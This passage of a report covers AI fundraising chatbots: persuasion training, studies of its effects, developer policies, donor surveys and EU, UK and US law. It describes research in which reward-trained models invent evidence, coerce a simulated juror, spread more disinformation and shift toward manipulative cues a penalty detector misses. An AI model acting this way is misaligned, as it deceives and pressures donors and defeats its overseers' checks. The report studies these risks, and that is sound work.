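| No | Yes | No | The chatbot tries to manipulate people and fails. Correct it anyway, because the attempt is still a process harm. |
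| No | Yes | Yes | The chatbot does harm for no gain. Stop. |

A "no" in the table may only mean that the test was too small. In the example above, if 40% of donors answered the question about regret, the charity would need about 17,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise in regretted gifts. Few charities have enough donors for a test that large, but several that use the same software could pool their results. People who resent an appeal may also be the least likely to answer a survey about it, so the charity should count unsubscribes, complaints and canceled gifts as well.

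The results apply only to the chatbot the charity tested. A new model, instruction or source of donor data can change its behavior, and the charity should then repeat at least the cue counts and claim checks. If the charity later trains the chatbot to avoid the cues, it will also need new human readers, because the chatbot may learn to avoid only what the judge can detect.

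## What a model learns when it is rewarded for persuading

A charity that records which conversations end in gifts could train its chatbot on the results. This would be post-training, which changes how a model behaves after it has learned to predict text. The experiments below defined success as a change of opinion or the approval of a simulated audience. None of them trained a model on real donations, so applying their results to fundraising is partly guesswork.

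### Ways to train a persuader

The simplest method is imitation. Developers collect texts that persuaded people and adjust the model to make it more likely to write such texts, word by word. A charity could use its most successful letters of the past ten years. The model would pick up whatever those letters had in common, including features unrelated to their success. If most went out in December, it would learn to mention Christmas. A related method, preference optimization, uses pairs of texts on the same subject and makes the model favor the more persuasive one.

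Another method leaves the chatbot unchanged and chooses among its drafts. A second model, the scorer, learns from past conversations to predict how much a reply will persuade someone. At each turn, the chatbot writes a dozen or more replies and sends the one with the highest score. It can only send replies it could already have written, but if one draft in twenty exaggerates and the scorer rates exaggeration highly, donors will see exaggeration in far more than one reply in twenty.

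In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same task, each attempt earns a reward, and training makes the better attempts more likely. One common version compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a chatbot tries four appeals on similar donors, and they raise 5p, 10p, 15p and 30p. The average is 15p, so training makes the last appeal more likely and the first two less likely. The calculation uses only the amount raised, not the donor's reason for giving, so if the 30p appeal used an invented deadline, the chatbot becomes more likely to invent deadlines.

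Reinforcement learning needs thousands of attempts, so researchers usually use another model to simulate the audience. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) rewarded a model for moving a simulated listener toward a claim. A model with only 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) became about as persuasive as much larger ones. It also became more persuasive with listener models it had not trained against. Forty-five people reviewed transcripts from this setup and judged that the simulated listener's changes in belief were generally reasonable in direction and size.

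Cheng and You based their experiment on an economic theory in which the persuader never lies. The persuader chooses which true facts to reveal and when, and often gains more by revealing some than by revealing all or none. A charity's chatbot could therefore learn to mislead donors by omission even if every sentence it wrote was true.

### More persuasive and less accurate

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested imitation and draft selection on people. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Post-training with these methods raised persuasiveness by up to 51%.

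Nearly all of the gain came from using a scorer, trained on 56,283 conversations, to choose among a model's drafts. This increased the effect of open models, whose weights anyone can download, by 2.3 percentage points on average. A small Llama model's effect on opinions rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

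Choosing among drafts added much less, about 0.6 points, for models that companies such as OpenAI had already post-trained. This may be because these models' drafts are too similar for the choice to matter much. A charity that uses a leading commercial model might gain just as little.

Personalization added 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no version added more than one point. Hackenburg and colleagues trained the model or the scorer on people's attitudes and demographics in some versions, so a poor prompt alone doesn't explain the small effect. Choosing among drafts added about five times as much as personalization for the open models, but only slightly more than personalization for the commercial ones.

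The researchers also had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings of a sample agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Choosing among drafts reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Imitation, which had not made the models significantly more persuasive, raised that share by 4.9 points.

Accuracy fell much more after post-training by OpenAI, whose methods the researchers could not see. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that 30% of claims were inaccurate under the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, compared with 16% on average.

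The false claims may not have made the models more persuasive. Telling one model to use made-up information did not increase its persuasiveness, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Training may push models to make more claims, including false ones when they run out of accurate ones. If so, a charity could remove the false claims without losing many donations.

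In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found that imitation worked better than preference optimization. They had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political issues. Training the model to imitate persuasive texts increased its effect on readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the same model before this training. Preference optimization then added 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. This second stage reused the texts from the first, so the model may have had little left to learn from them.

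Dalmiere and colleagues also found that texts by GPT-4 changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did, which is surprising given how well GPT-4 has done in other experiments. Their findings may depend heavily on the prompts and texts they used. Together with the larger study, these results suggest that imitation can help a model that starts out weak at persuading, though not reliably.

### Invented evidence at the Old Bailey

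*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what a model does to earn its reward. The study used records of 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could check whether it had made something up. Another played a juror and, after each of three rounds, stated the probability that the defendant was guilty.

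The prosecutor's reward was:

reward = juror's final belief − juror's initial belief + a small bonus for correct formatting

The researchers prompted the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented, but they did not make the reward depend on honesty. They trained two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, for 100 steps. Before training, the smaller model raised a stubborn juror's estimate of the probability of guilt from 10% to about 59%, and the larger one raised it to about 47%. After training, both raised it to about 96%.

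They also made up more evidence, and with the stubborn juror, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The researchers had defined 11 "misaligned" strategies, some that distort the facts and others that coerce the listener, and the average number used per trial rose by more than 25%. The largest increases were in false information, misrepresentation of real evidence, and "belief coercion," which means telling the juror what to conclude.

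In one case, about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note that was not in the evidence. It also cited surveillance video from a public house, although the case took place a century or so before such video existed. It told the juror that, given the evidence, the probability of guilt was now above 90%.

Across 8,800 practice trials, logical argument was associated with larger changes in belief, as were false information and coercion. The reward did not favor dishonesty as such, but an honest argument received no more reward than an invented one that worked equally well.

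Some of the invented claims look more like confusion than lying. Wei and colleagues showed the models their own invented claims and asked whether they were true. The longer a model had trained, the more often it accepted the same false claims, and it made more mistakes when answering as a prosecutor. A charity therefore can't rely on a trained chatbot to check its own facts.

These results probably exaggerate how well fabrication would work on people. The juror's instructions said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so the juror had no reason to doubt the surveillance video. In the political experiments, where people could doubt what they read, telling a model to fabricate did not make it detectably more persuasive. Donors may be less trusting than the juror but more trusting than the people in those experiments, since most people expect a registered charity to get its facts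 right.

### What reduced the bad habits

Wei and colleagues found that instructions alone did little to reduce misaligned strategies. Giving the prosecutor a full list of permitted and forbidden strategies cut misaligned ones by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one before training began. Having the models first imitate clean arguments written by the more capable GPT-5.4-mini cut misaligned strategies by 45% in the smaller model and 16% in the larger one. Both improvements wore off as the models trained for persuasion. In some cases, a model correctly listed the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning, then used them in its argument.

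Teaching the models to recognize invented evidence also failed. They became almost perfect at spotting it but used about as many misaligned strategies as before.

Changing the reward worked better. A judge model checked for the 11 strategies, and each one it found reduced the reward by 0.3. With this penalty and the list of rules, misaligned strategies fell by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. The change in the juror's belief grew by only 27% and 26%, compared with roughly 76% and 132% in the unpenalized runs. Adding the clean examples gave the best results. Misaligned strategies fell by 72% and 60%, and persuasiveness rose by 31% and 49%.

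The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, possibly because it applied to each strategy only once per trial. A prosecutor that had invented one piece of evidence could invent five more without further penalty. A charity that copied the method should penalize every false claim.

The same model also played the juror, imposed the penalty and counted the strategies at the end, so some of the improvement could reflect habits that this judge misses. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 trials, which is reassuring, but they saw its verdicts before giving their own.

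For a charity, the biggest gap is that the list of forbidden strategies leaves out appeals to guilt and fear, time pressure and claims of scarcity, which Wei and colleagues classed as acceptable. An invented deadline would still count as false information, but a chatbot trained with this penalty could make donors feel very guilty without being penalized. Google DeepMind's researchers count several of these tactics, including appeals to guilt, as manipulative cues. What a penalty discourages therefore depends on whose definition of manipulation it uses.

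### When audiences pick the winner

Charities also compete with one another for attention. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how competition affects a model. They had two small models write product ads, election messages and social media posts, with instructions to stay truthful. Each time, 20 simulated people chose between two drafts, and the model trained on the winner.

In the worst case, the share of a model's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% after training, which the paper reports as a 189% increase. The trained model's posts beat the original's 57.5% of the time. The other model also wrote more popular posts after training, but its disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Misrepresentation in ads, disinformation and populist rhetoric in election messages, and encouragement of unsafe behavior in social media posts all increased in both models,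 mostly by small amounts. For example, misrepresentation in ads rose from 2.3% to 2.6% for the model whose sales improved most clearly.

El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% increase raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. El and Zou tested one result with people, who preferred the trained model's ads in 56% of 925 comparisons. They did not check whether those people would have minded the false claims.

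Optimizing a model for an audience often makes it less honest, but how much depends on the model and the task, and occasionally the model becomes more honest. A charity therefore can't assume that its own chatbot will match the average.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose an honest appeal raises 15p per donor and a guilt appeal, which contains one manipulative cue, raises 19p. A chatbot rewarded only for donations will learn to use the guilt appeal. If the charity subtracts 5p from the reward for each manipulative cue, and its detector catches every one, the guilt appeal earns 14p and the chatbot will learn to use the honest appeal instead.

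Detectors miss some cues, however. If this one catches 70% of them, the average penalty on a guilt appeal is only 3.5p. Its reward is then 15.5p, and guilt wins again. To make honesty win, the penalty has to satisfy:

detection rate × penalty > extra money from guilt

With a detection rate of 0.7 and an extra 4p from guilt, the penalty must exceed 4 / 0.7, or about 5.7p.

| Penalty per detected cue | Reward for honest appeal | Reward for guilt appeal, all cues caught | Reward for guilt appeal, 70% caught |
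|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15p | 19p | 19p |
| 5p | 15p | 14p | 15.5p |
| 6p | 15p | 13p | 14.8p |
| 10p | 15p | 9p | 12p |

Detectors also raise false alarms, so the charity can't just set a very high penalty to be safe. If this detector wrongly flags 10% of honest appeals, the penalty has to exceed 4 / (0.7 − 0.1), or about 6.7p. A very high penalty would teach the chatbot to avoid any honest sentence that resembles guilt, and it might stop mentioning hungry children altogether.

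The calculation also assumes that the detector misses cues at random. Suppose it always catches seven common ways of making people feel guilty and never catches three subtler ones. It still catches 70% if the chatbot uses all ten equally often. But reinforcement learning would steer the chatbot toward the three undetected ones, which earn the full 19p however high the penalty is. This is a serious weakness because automated judges and people often disagree about borderline cues. Only a better detector, or people who read the conversations, can fix it.

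Guilt may not raise an extra 4p in practice. In dialogues between people, guilt appeals were associated with fewer donations. But if another cue raises more money, a chatbot rewarded for donations will tend to learn to use it, and the charity may not have set its detector to look for that cue.

### Whether a good goal should change the training

A model rewarded for donations gets the same reward whether the money buys mosquito nets or goes to a swindler. A developer could try to account for the difference by letting the model use guilt and pressure in training only for good causes. Even someone who thinks saving lives can justify a manipulative appeal would still have to decide whether it justifies teaching a model to manipulate, because the model keeps that skill after the appeal is over.

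Some evidence suggests that such habits spread. Wei and colleagues trained their models only as prosecutors, then tested them in two other roles, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. The models invented more claims in both, even though the nutritionist's goal was to help a patient have more energy. Nobody has yet trained a model to manipulate people for a good cause and then tested whether it also does so for a bad one. It seems likely that it would, since a guilt appeal for malaria nets needs much the same wording as one for a fake charity.

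A model also has no good way to check the goal it is given, because it receives only text and a swindler can copy a real charity's instructions word for word. The developer could instead ask for a charity's registration and bank details before unlocking the stronger techniques. That would stop some fraud, but it would not show that the charity does much good, and nearly every fundraiser would apply. If the developer released the model's weights, nobody would be left to do the checking.

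A developer could instead restrict persuasion techniques regardless of the goal. The model then wouldn't have to assess whether a cause is good, but it would need accurate information about the charity to distinguish a real deadline from a false one. The evidence on transfer is encouraging. Models penalized while playing prosecutors also behaved better as house sellers and nutritionists, and when a different model played the juror. These were all simulations, and nobody has tested whether the restraint lasts through a long fundraising campaign with real donors.

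In the invented example, the restriction means beneficiaries receive 4p less per donor. It also does not stop people from using honest persuasion for bad ends. A chatbot that is good at selecting true facts for a children's charity could select them just as well for a tobacco company.

The most cautious policy is not to train models for persuasion at all, which leaves no new skill to transfer and no goal to verify. A charity that uses a leading model may lose little by this. Choosing among drafts added only 0.6 points to such models' effect on opinions, and in the Save the Children experiment Claude, a general-purpose model, already raised far more than professional canvassers did.

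But models can become more persuasive without anyone intending it, as may have happened with GPT-4o between 2024 and 2025. The policy also needs to cover more than training in the strict sense. A charity that generates a hundred appeals, tests them on donors and keeps the one that raises the most has selected only for donations, even though it has not trained a model. Choosing among drafts worked the same way in the political experiments, where accuracy fell even though the model had not changed.

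Of the two policies that allow training, restricting techniques regardless of the goal has better support than permitting them for certain goals. Permitting them by goal depends on a check that a model can't make. It also assumes that trained habits stay within the uses the developer intended, but they spread beyond those uses in the one experiment that tested this. For most charities, though, the sensible choice is not to train on donations at all until someone shows that doing so raises much more money than a good prompt.

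### What the developers' own rules cover

OpenAI's rule comes closest to restricting techniques regardless of the goal. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's formal framework for how its models behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026), commits the company to preventing the use of its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. A chatbot that writes a different appeal to each of 30,000 donors is both targeted and scaled, and the commitment makes no exception for good causes. Whether it covers a guilt appeal depends on whether guilt counts as manipulation, which the commitment does not specify.

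Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) starts from the model's character. Anthropic wants Claude to be very helpful while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive", and compares it to a person who has good values and is excellent at their job. An invented deadline is plainly deceptive, but a sincere guilt appeal deceives nobody, so Claude would have to judge whether the appeal is unethical, and a good cause could affect that judgment. This approach is more flexible than a fixed list of forbidden cues, but it makes what the model will refuse to write harder for a charity to predict.

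Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in its framework for severe risks. A model that reaches this level is capable enough to do severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Google DeepMind (2026) still described the threshold as exploratory. It covers the risk that someone will misuse a highly manipulative model to cause large-scale harm. The harm from a charity using a model to pressure people into giving £10 each would probably fall far below this threshold, so any protection for those donors would have to come from Google's other policies.

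In the April 2026 version of the framework, Google DeepMind added lower thresholds for some other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but not for manipulation. If a model reaches the manipulation threshold, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it to the public, but not before using it internally. It may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. A developer that follows this reasoning can relax its standards when its rivals do, much like a charity that pressures donors because other charities do.

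All three companies' rules cover only their own models. A charity, or a firm that sells software to charities, could download another developer's open model and train it on donations, and none of those rules would apply. In the political experiments, a small open model with a learned scorer was about as persuasive as GPT-4o.

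## What donors are told and what the rules require

In the Save the Children experiment, people did not know whether they were chatting with Claude or a professional canvasser. A charity that uses a chatbot to talk to its own donors has to decide what to tell them, and EU law has settled part of that decision since August 2026.

### What donors say

*Donor Perceptions of AI* (Chappell and Koshy, 2026) surveyed 1,020 American donors in September 2026. Of these, 32.3% said they would be less likely to give to a charity that announced it was using AI, and 11.0% said they would be more likely. AI-personalized appeals made 40.3% uncomfortable.

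From a list of ways charities might use AI, donors most often marked bots that pose as people as a concern (70.2%), compared with 36.1% for support chatbots and 32.0% for AI-written appeals and reports. The wording of that option describes a deception, so many of these donors may object more to being deceived than to the use of a bot.

Donors don't seem to be getting used to the idea. Between 2024 and 2026, the share who called themselves very familiar with AI rose from 31.6% to 49.7%, but the share who would give less hardly changed, from 31.4% to 32.3%. Even among those very familiar with AI, 29.0% would be less likely to give. But the surveys sampled different people, so the figures can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

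Both authors work in fundraising. Chappell was an executive at DonorSearch when he warned in 2024 about bots manipulating donors, and Koshy advises charities on raising money. They paid for the survey themselves. People who advise charities on AI may benefit from evidence that donors are worried, though people who sell AI tools would prefer evidence that they aren't.

Neon One, which sells fundraising software, takes a much more cheerful tone in *AI Donor Perceptions* (2026) than Chappell and Koshy do, but the two surveys' results are closer than the difference in tone suggests. Of the 2,007 American donors Neon One surveyed, 94% approved of charities using AI in their daily operations, and 57.7% said it would make no difference to their giving if AI decided when and how to ask them. In Chappell and Koshy's survey, 56.8% said that an announcement about AI would not change their giving or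 that it would depend on the use. And 71.6% of Neon One's donors thought it moderately or very important for a human to help write the messages they receive.

The format of a survey question can also change the answers a great deal. In 2026, Chappell and Koshy asked donors to rank six options for what might make them more comfortable with AI, and 21.0% ranked "nothing would make me comfortable" first. When the same options appeared as a checklist in 2025, only 3% ticked "nothing would make me comfortable".

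### What donors do

People may react differently to an actual appeal. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes three experiments by Thomas Talhelm of the University of Chicago and colleagues in China. In the first, 345 people read an appeal for a fictional girl with a serious illness. The researchers presented the fundraiser as either an AI or a human, and told the story in either the first person ("I") or the third ("she"). Each participant had 100 tokens, later converted into money, and could give the girl any number of them.

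| Average tokens given | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| AI fundraiser | 69.8 | 44.8 |
| Human fundraiser | 50.2 | 74.7 |

The AI raised much less than the human when the appeal was in the third person but much more when it was in the first, so a simple dislike of AI fundraisers doesn't explain the results. Averaged over both styles, the AI received about 57 tokens and the human about 62.

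Talhelm had expected the opposite pattern. The researchers found that sympathy for the person in need, not the fundraiser's credibility, explained the observed pattern. In the third experiment, the pattern disappeared when the appeal described an anonymous group. Other researchers need to replicate the result, because changing a pronoun produced a gap of about 25 tokens, several times the effect of a typical fundraising technique.

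The AI's more successful style is also hard to use honestly, because an AI that says "I lost my home" has not lost anything. A charity could fairly use the first person only if it made clear whose story the AI was telling.

All of these participants knew when an appeal came from an AI. Chicago Booth reports that AI messages designed to pass as human did worse, which suggests that a charity gains nothing by hiding its use of AI. But in some other experiments, people were less willing to donate after learning that AI had designed an appeal, apparently because they suspected manipulation. The drop was smaller when the charity explained that AI had reduced its overhead. Those experiments measured willingness to give, which may not predict actual donations.

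The University of Bern experiment, *Donations in the digital age*, should help, because the researchers measure real gifts and tell participants whether they are chatting with a machine or a person. They expect people to give more in either chat than on a web form, and the most when chatting with a person, because people care how they look to others. The trial is due to finish in February 2027.

### Why the answers and the gifts differ

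In Chappell and Koshy's survey, donors imagined a charity announcing that it used AI, and the question didn't mention anyone in need. In Talhelm's experiment, participants read about a sick girl, and the fundraiser's identity was one detail among several. Survey respondents could also disapprove of AI without consequence, while acting on that disapproval in the experiment meant giving less to the girl.

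Talhelm suggests another explanation, "pluralistic ignorance": people may privately accept AI but keep quiet because they assume others don't. This might explain why public discussion is so skeptical, but it is less convincing for an anonymous online survey, where nobody else sees the answers.

The experiments could also understate donors' objections. Participants had no history with the charity and no mailing list to leave. A real donor who feels tricked might give today and cancel next year, which the experiments couldn't measure because participants made only a single decision about tokens.

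Donors say in surveys that they dislike bots posing as people, and in experiments the messages that posed as human did worse. A charity would be wrong to ignore the surveys because of the experiments, especially since people can object to a method and still give. In the headset study by Wei, Qu and colleagues, learning about the sensing lowered participants' ratings of the chatbot but did not clearly reduce its effect on their opinions.

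### What disclosure can do

A charity can tell donors that an AI is speaking, that the AI tailored the message, or which data it used, and each disclosure addresses a different concern.

| What the charity discloses | Worry it answers | Worry it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| An AI is speaking | Donors may think they are talking to a person | The AI may use guilt, false figures or private data |
| The charity tailored the message | Donors can't tell that others received something different | They don't know which trait or weakness the charity used |
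| Which data it used, and why | The charity may be using private knowledge in secret | The appeal may still be false or apply open pressure |

Telling donors that an AI is speaking may also ease the social pressure that DellaVigna and colleagues measured in door-to-door fundraising. Donations may then fall, but a charity shouldn't count the whole drop as a loss, since some of those donations would have come from people who wished nobody had asked.

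A notice about how a charity uses donors' data has to be specific. Few charities would time a letter to a death in the family if they had to disclose the timing, so in such cases the requirement protects donors mainly by discouraging charities from sending the letter.

No notice makes an invented deadline acceptable. The charity has to remove it.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans some kinds of manipulation and separately requires that people be told when they are interacting with a chatbot. It can also apply to organizations outside the EU whose systems interact with people in the EU.

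The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone markets, launches or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques are meant to distort people's behavior, or in fact do so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
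4. The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition is broad enough to include techniques that exploit biases or circumstances that make a person easier to influence, even if nobody intends the manipulation. A chatbot that learned to deceive donors because doing so raised its reward could meet it. However, the European Commission does not consider advertising or personalization manipulative in itself, and it accepts that lawful persuasion can appeal to emotion.

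Most fundraising falls outside the ban because the ban requires significant harm. The Commission's factors for assessing harm include how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it can be reversed. But affecting many people is not enough unless the effect on each of them is significant. A chatbot that tricked 30,000 donors out of €10 each might therefore be outside the ban, despite taking €300,000 in total, while one that talked a single person with dementia out of their savings could well fall within it. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a business, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

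The duty to disclose chatbots applies whether or not they cause harm. It took effect on 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to comply. People must be told that they are dealing with an AI no later than the start of the first interaction. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a vague word such as "assistant." An agent that contacts people must also disclose whom it is acting for. Disclosure is not required when it is obvious that the other party is an AI, but a charity could rarely rely on this exception, because the Commission rules it out for systems open to a public that includes children, elderly people or others who might not realize they are dealing with an AI.

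This duty falls on the system's provider, which is normally the vendor if a charity uses a ready-made chatbot. A charity that develops its own chatbot and launches it under its own name is the provider. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, with a lower ceiling for small businesses.

These rules mostly don't apply to a personal letter, even if a language model wrote every word. A letter is not an interactive system, and the Act's separate labeling rule for AI-written text covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as an unreviewed web article about a famine. In a live exchange, a charity can also leave out the notice if staff properly review the AI's replies and send them themselves. It is not enough that someone could step in. An agent like Scarlet, whose supervisor does not approve individual messages, would have to identify itself to donors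 in the EU.

The European Union did not delay the chatbot disclosure requirement, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Some reports of a delay concern a different duty, the marking of AI-generated content. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave makers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks that help software detect such content. The regulation amended the Act shortly before the August deadline and entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It also added bans concerning sexual images made without consent and child abuse material.

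The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means.

### Data protection and fundraising codes

Under the AI Act, donors must be told that they are talking to a machine, but a charity generally does not have to explain why they received a particular appeal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it come closer to requiring that explanation. Under both, a charity needs a legal basis for profiling donors, such as their consent or a legitimate interest that the donors' own interests do not outweigh. The charity must tell people how it uses their data, including data it got from elsewhere. If a donor objects to profiling for direct marketing, which includes fundraising, the charity must stop.

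European law gives extra protection to data about health, religion and political opinions. The profiles used for tailoring in Caffier and colleagues' experiments included religion and politics, so a European charity would usually need its donors' explicit consent to build similar ones. The experiments suggest that it would gain little from them.

In December 2016, under an earlier law, the UK's Information Commissioner fined the RSPCA £25,000 and the British Heart Foundation £18,000, partly for screening donors for wealth without properly telling them. Language models can now draw far more detailed conclusions from the same records, and charities still have a duty to tell donors.

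Data protection law offers limited protection against manipulation. A charity can send a letter that tries to make every recipient feel guilty without profiling anyone, and even an accurate privacy notice may have few readers. The law may also change, as proposed amendments to the GDPR were still going through the EU's legislative process in July 2026 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

The UK's Code of Fundraising Practice, whose current version took effect in November 2025, deals with pressure more directly. It forbids fundraisers from misleading people, putting undue pressure on them or intruding unreasonably on their privacy, and it requires care with people in vulnerable circumstances. These general duties apply whether a person or a chatbot asks for the money. A breach doesn't require significant harm, so undue pressure to give £10 can be enough. The Fundraising Regulator investigates complaints,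 recommends changes and publishes its findings, but it cannot impose fines.

Professional codes are voluntary, and some predate AI fundraising. The Donor Bill of Rights, which American fundraising bodies drew up in the 1990s, says donors should know whether the people asking them for money are volunteers, employees or hired solicitors. An AI agent is none of these, but the rule is meant to let donors judge who is asking and why, so a charity that takes the code seriously should also tell them when an AI agent is asking.

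### American law

American rules depend heavily on the state. California's bot law, passed in 2018, bans using an undisclosed bot to deceive people online to sell them something or influence their vote. Asking for a charitable donation is not obviously either of these, so a fundraising bot could probably pose as a person without breaking that law. Other states have passed chatbot laws with different scopes, and a charity that raises money nationally has to check each one.

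Charity law covers deception by any means, so an invented matching deadline is legally risky whether a person or a model writes it. Most states require charities to register before they ask the public for money, and state attorneys general can sue over false claims.

The Supreme Court treats charitable appeals as protected speech, which limits what states can require fundraisers to say. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), it struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of past donations had reached the charities. But the Court also indicated that a state could require fundraisers to disclose that they are professionals. A short notice that the fundraiser is an AI seems similar to that disclosure, so a law requiring the notice would have a fair chance of surviving a court challenge.

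Phone calls have stricter rules. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under federal law, so a charity generally needs a person's consent before calling their cell phone with an AI-generated voice.

### A pre-ticked gift and a bereavement appeal

Two of the sample appeals from the discussion of manipulation show how much these rules leave open. The conclusions below are inferences from the rules, and no court has ruled on either example.

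An ordinary pre-ticked box for monthly giving involves no AI, so the AI Act does not apply to it. Even if a model chose which donors saw the box, an unwanted €10 a month would rarely be the significant harm that the Act's ban on manipulation requires, though it could become one for a poor donor who missed it for years. The EU's Digital Services Act bans manipulative design on online platforms, but a charity's own donation page is not usually a platform in that sense. EU consumer law does not require significant harm, but lawmakers wrote it for businesses that sell things, and it is hard to apply to gifts.

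Under the GDPR, a pre-ticked box does not count as consent to the use of personal data, so a charity that needs consent to send marketing emails can't pre-tick the box for the donor. The rules are much less clear on whether it can pre-tick a box that takes money from the donor.

In the UK, a pre-ticked box that donors could easily miss would probably break the fundraising code's rule against misleading people. In the US, a state could challenge it as deceptive. American regulators have doubted that existing law is enough, at least for politics, and in 2021 the Federal Election Commission unanimously recommended that Congress ban pre-ticked boxes for repeat political donations. A large, plainly worded box would be easier to defend almost everywhere, but it would still be contested because the charity ticks it hoping that some donors will leave it ticked.

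The AI Act's separate ban on exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation probably doesn't cover the appeal timed to an inferred bereavement. The European Commission excludes troubles that anyone may experience, such as loneliness, and bereavement seems to belong with these. The general ban on manipulation fits better. One of the Commission's examples of manipulation is a system that secretly reads consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. The bereavement appeal exploits a vulnerable moment in much the same way. A €10 gift would still be very unlikely to count as significant harm, but a large bequest from someone in acute grief might.

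The disclosure rules would not alert donors to the problem either. If staff send a letter, the charity need not mention AI. A chatbot that writes to a donor must say that it is an AI, but it need not say that it has inferred the death of the donor's mother. The Act also requires organizations to tell people when they use emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions from biometric data. That might cover a chatbot that read a donor's heart rate, but it would not cover software that guessed at grief from an obituary.

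Data protection law is the largest obstacle in Europe. The GDPR does not cover data about the dead, but an inference that a donor is bereaved is data about the donor. The charity would have to tell donors that it makes such inferences and show that its interest in raising money outweighs their interest in being left alone. It would struggle to do either if it kept the practice secret. A charity might argue that a line about "life events" in its privacy notice is enough, but a regulator might well disagree. The UK's fundraising code would also be a problem. Its 2019 version named the death of a loved one as a time when donors may need extra care, and the current version keeps the general duty.

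American donors have less protection. The US has no general federal privacy law, and most state privacy laws exempt nonprofits, although Colorado's does not. A charity in many states could probably send the letter lawfully if everything in it is true.

You can't tell a good appeal from a bad one by timing alone. Some people tell a charity about a death and ask how to give in the person's memory, and they would welcome a prompt reply. In much of the US, it would also be legal for a charity whose software had found the obituary to send the same words, just as soon after the death, to someone who had told it nothing.
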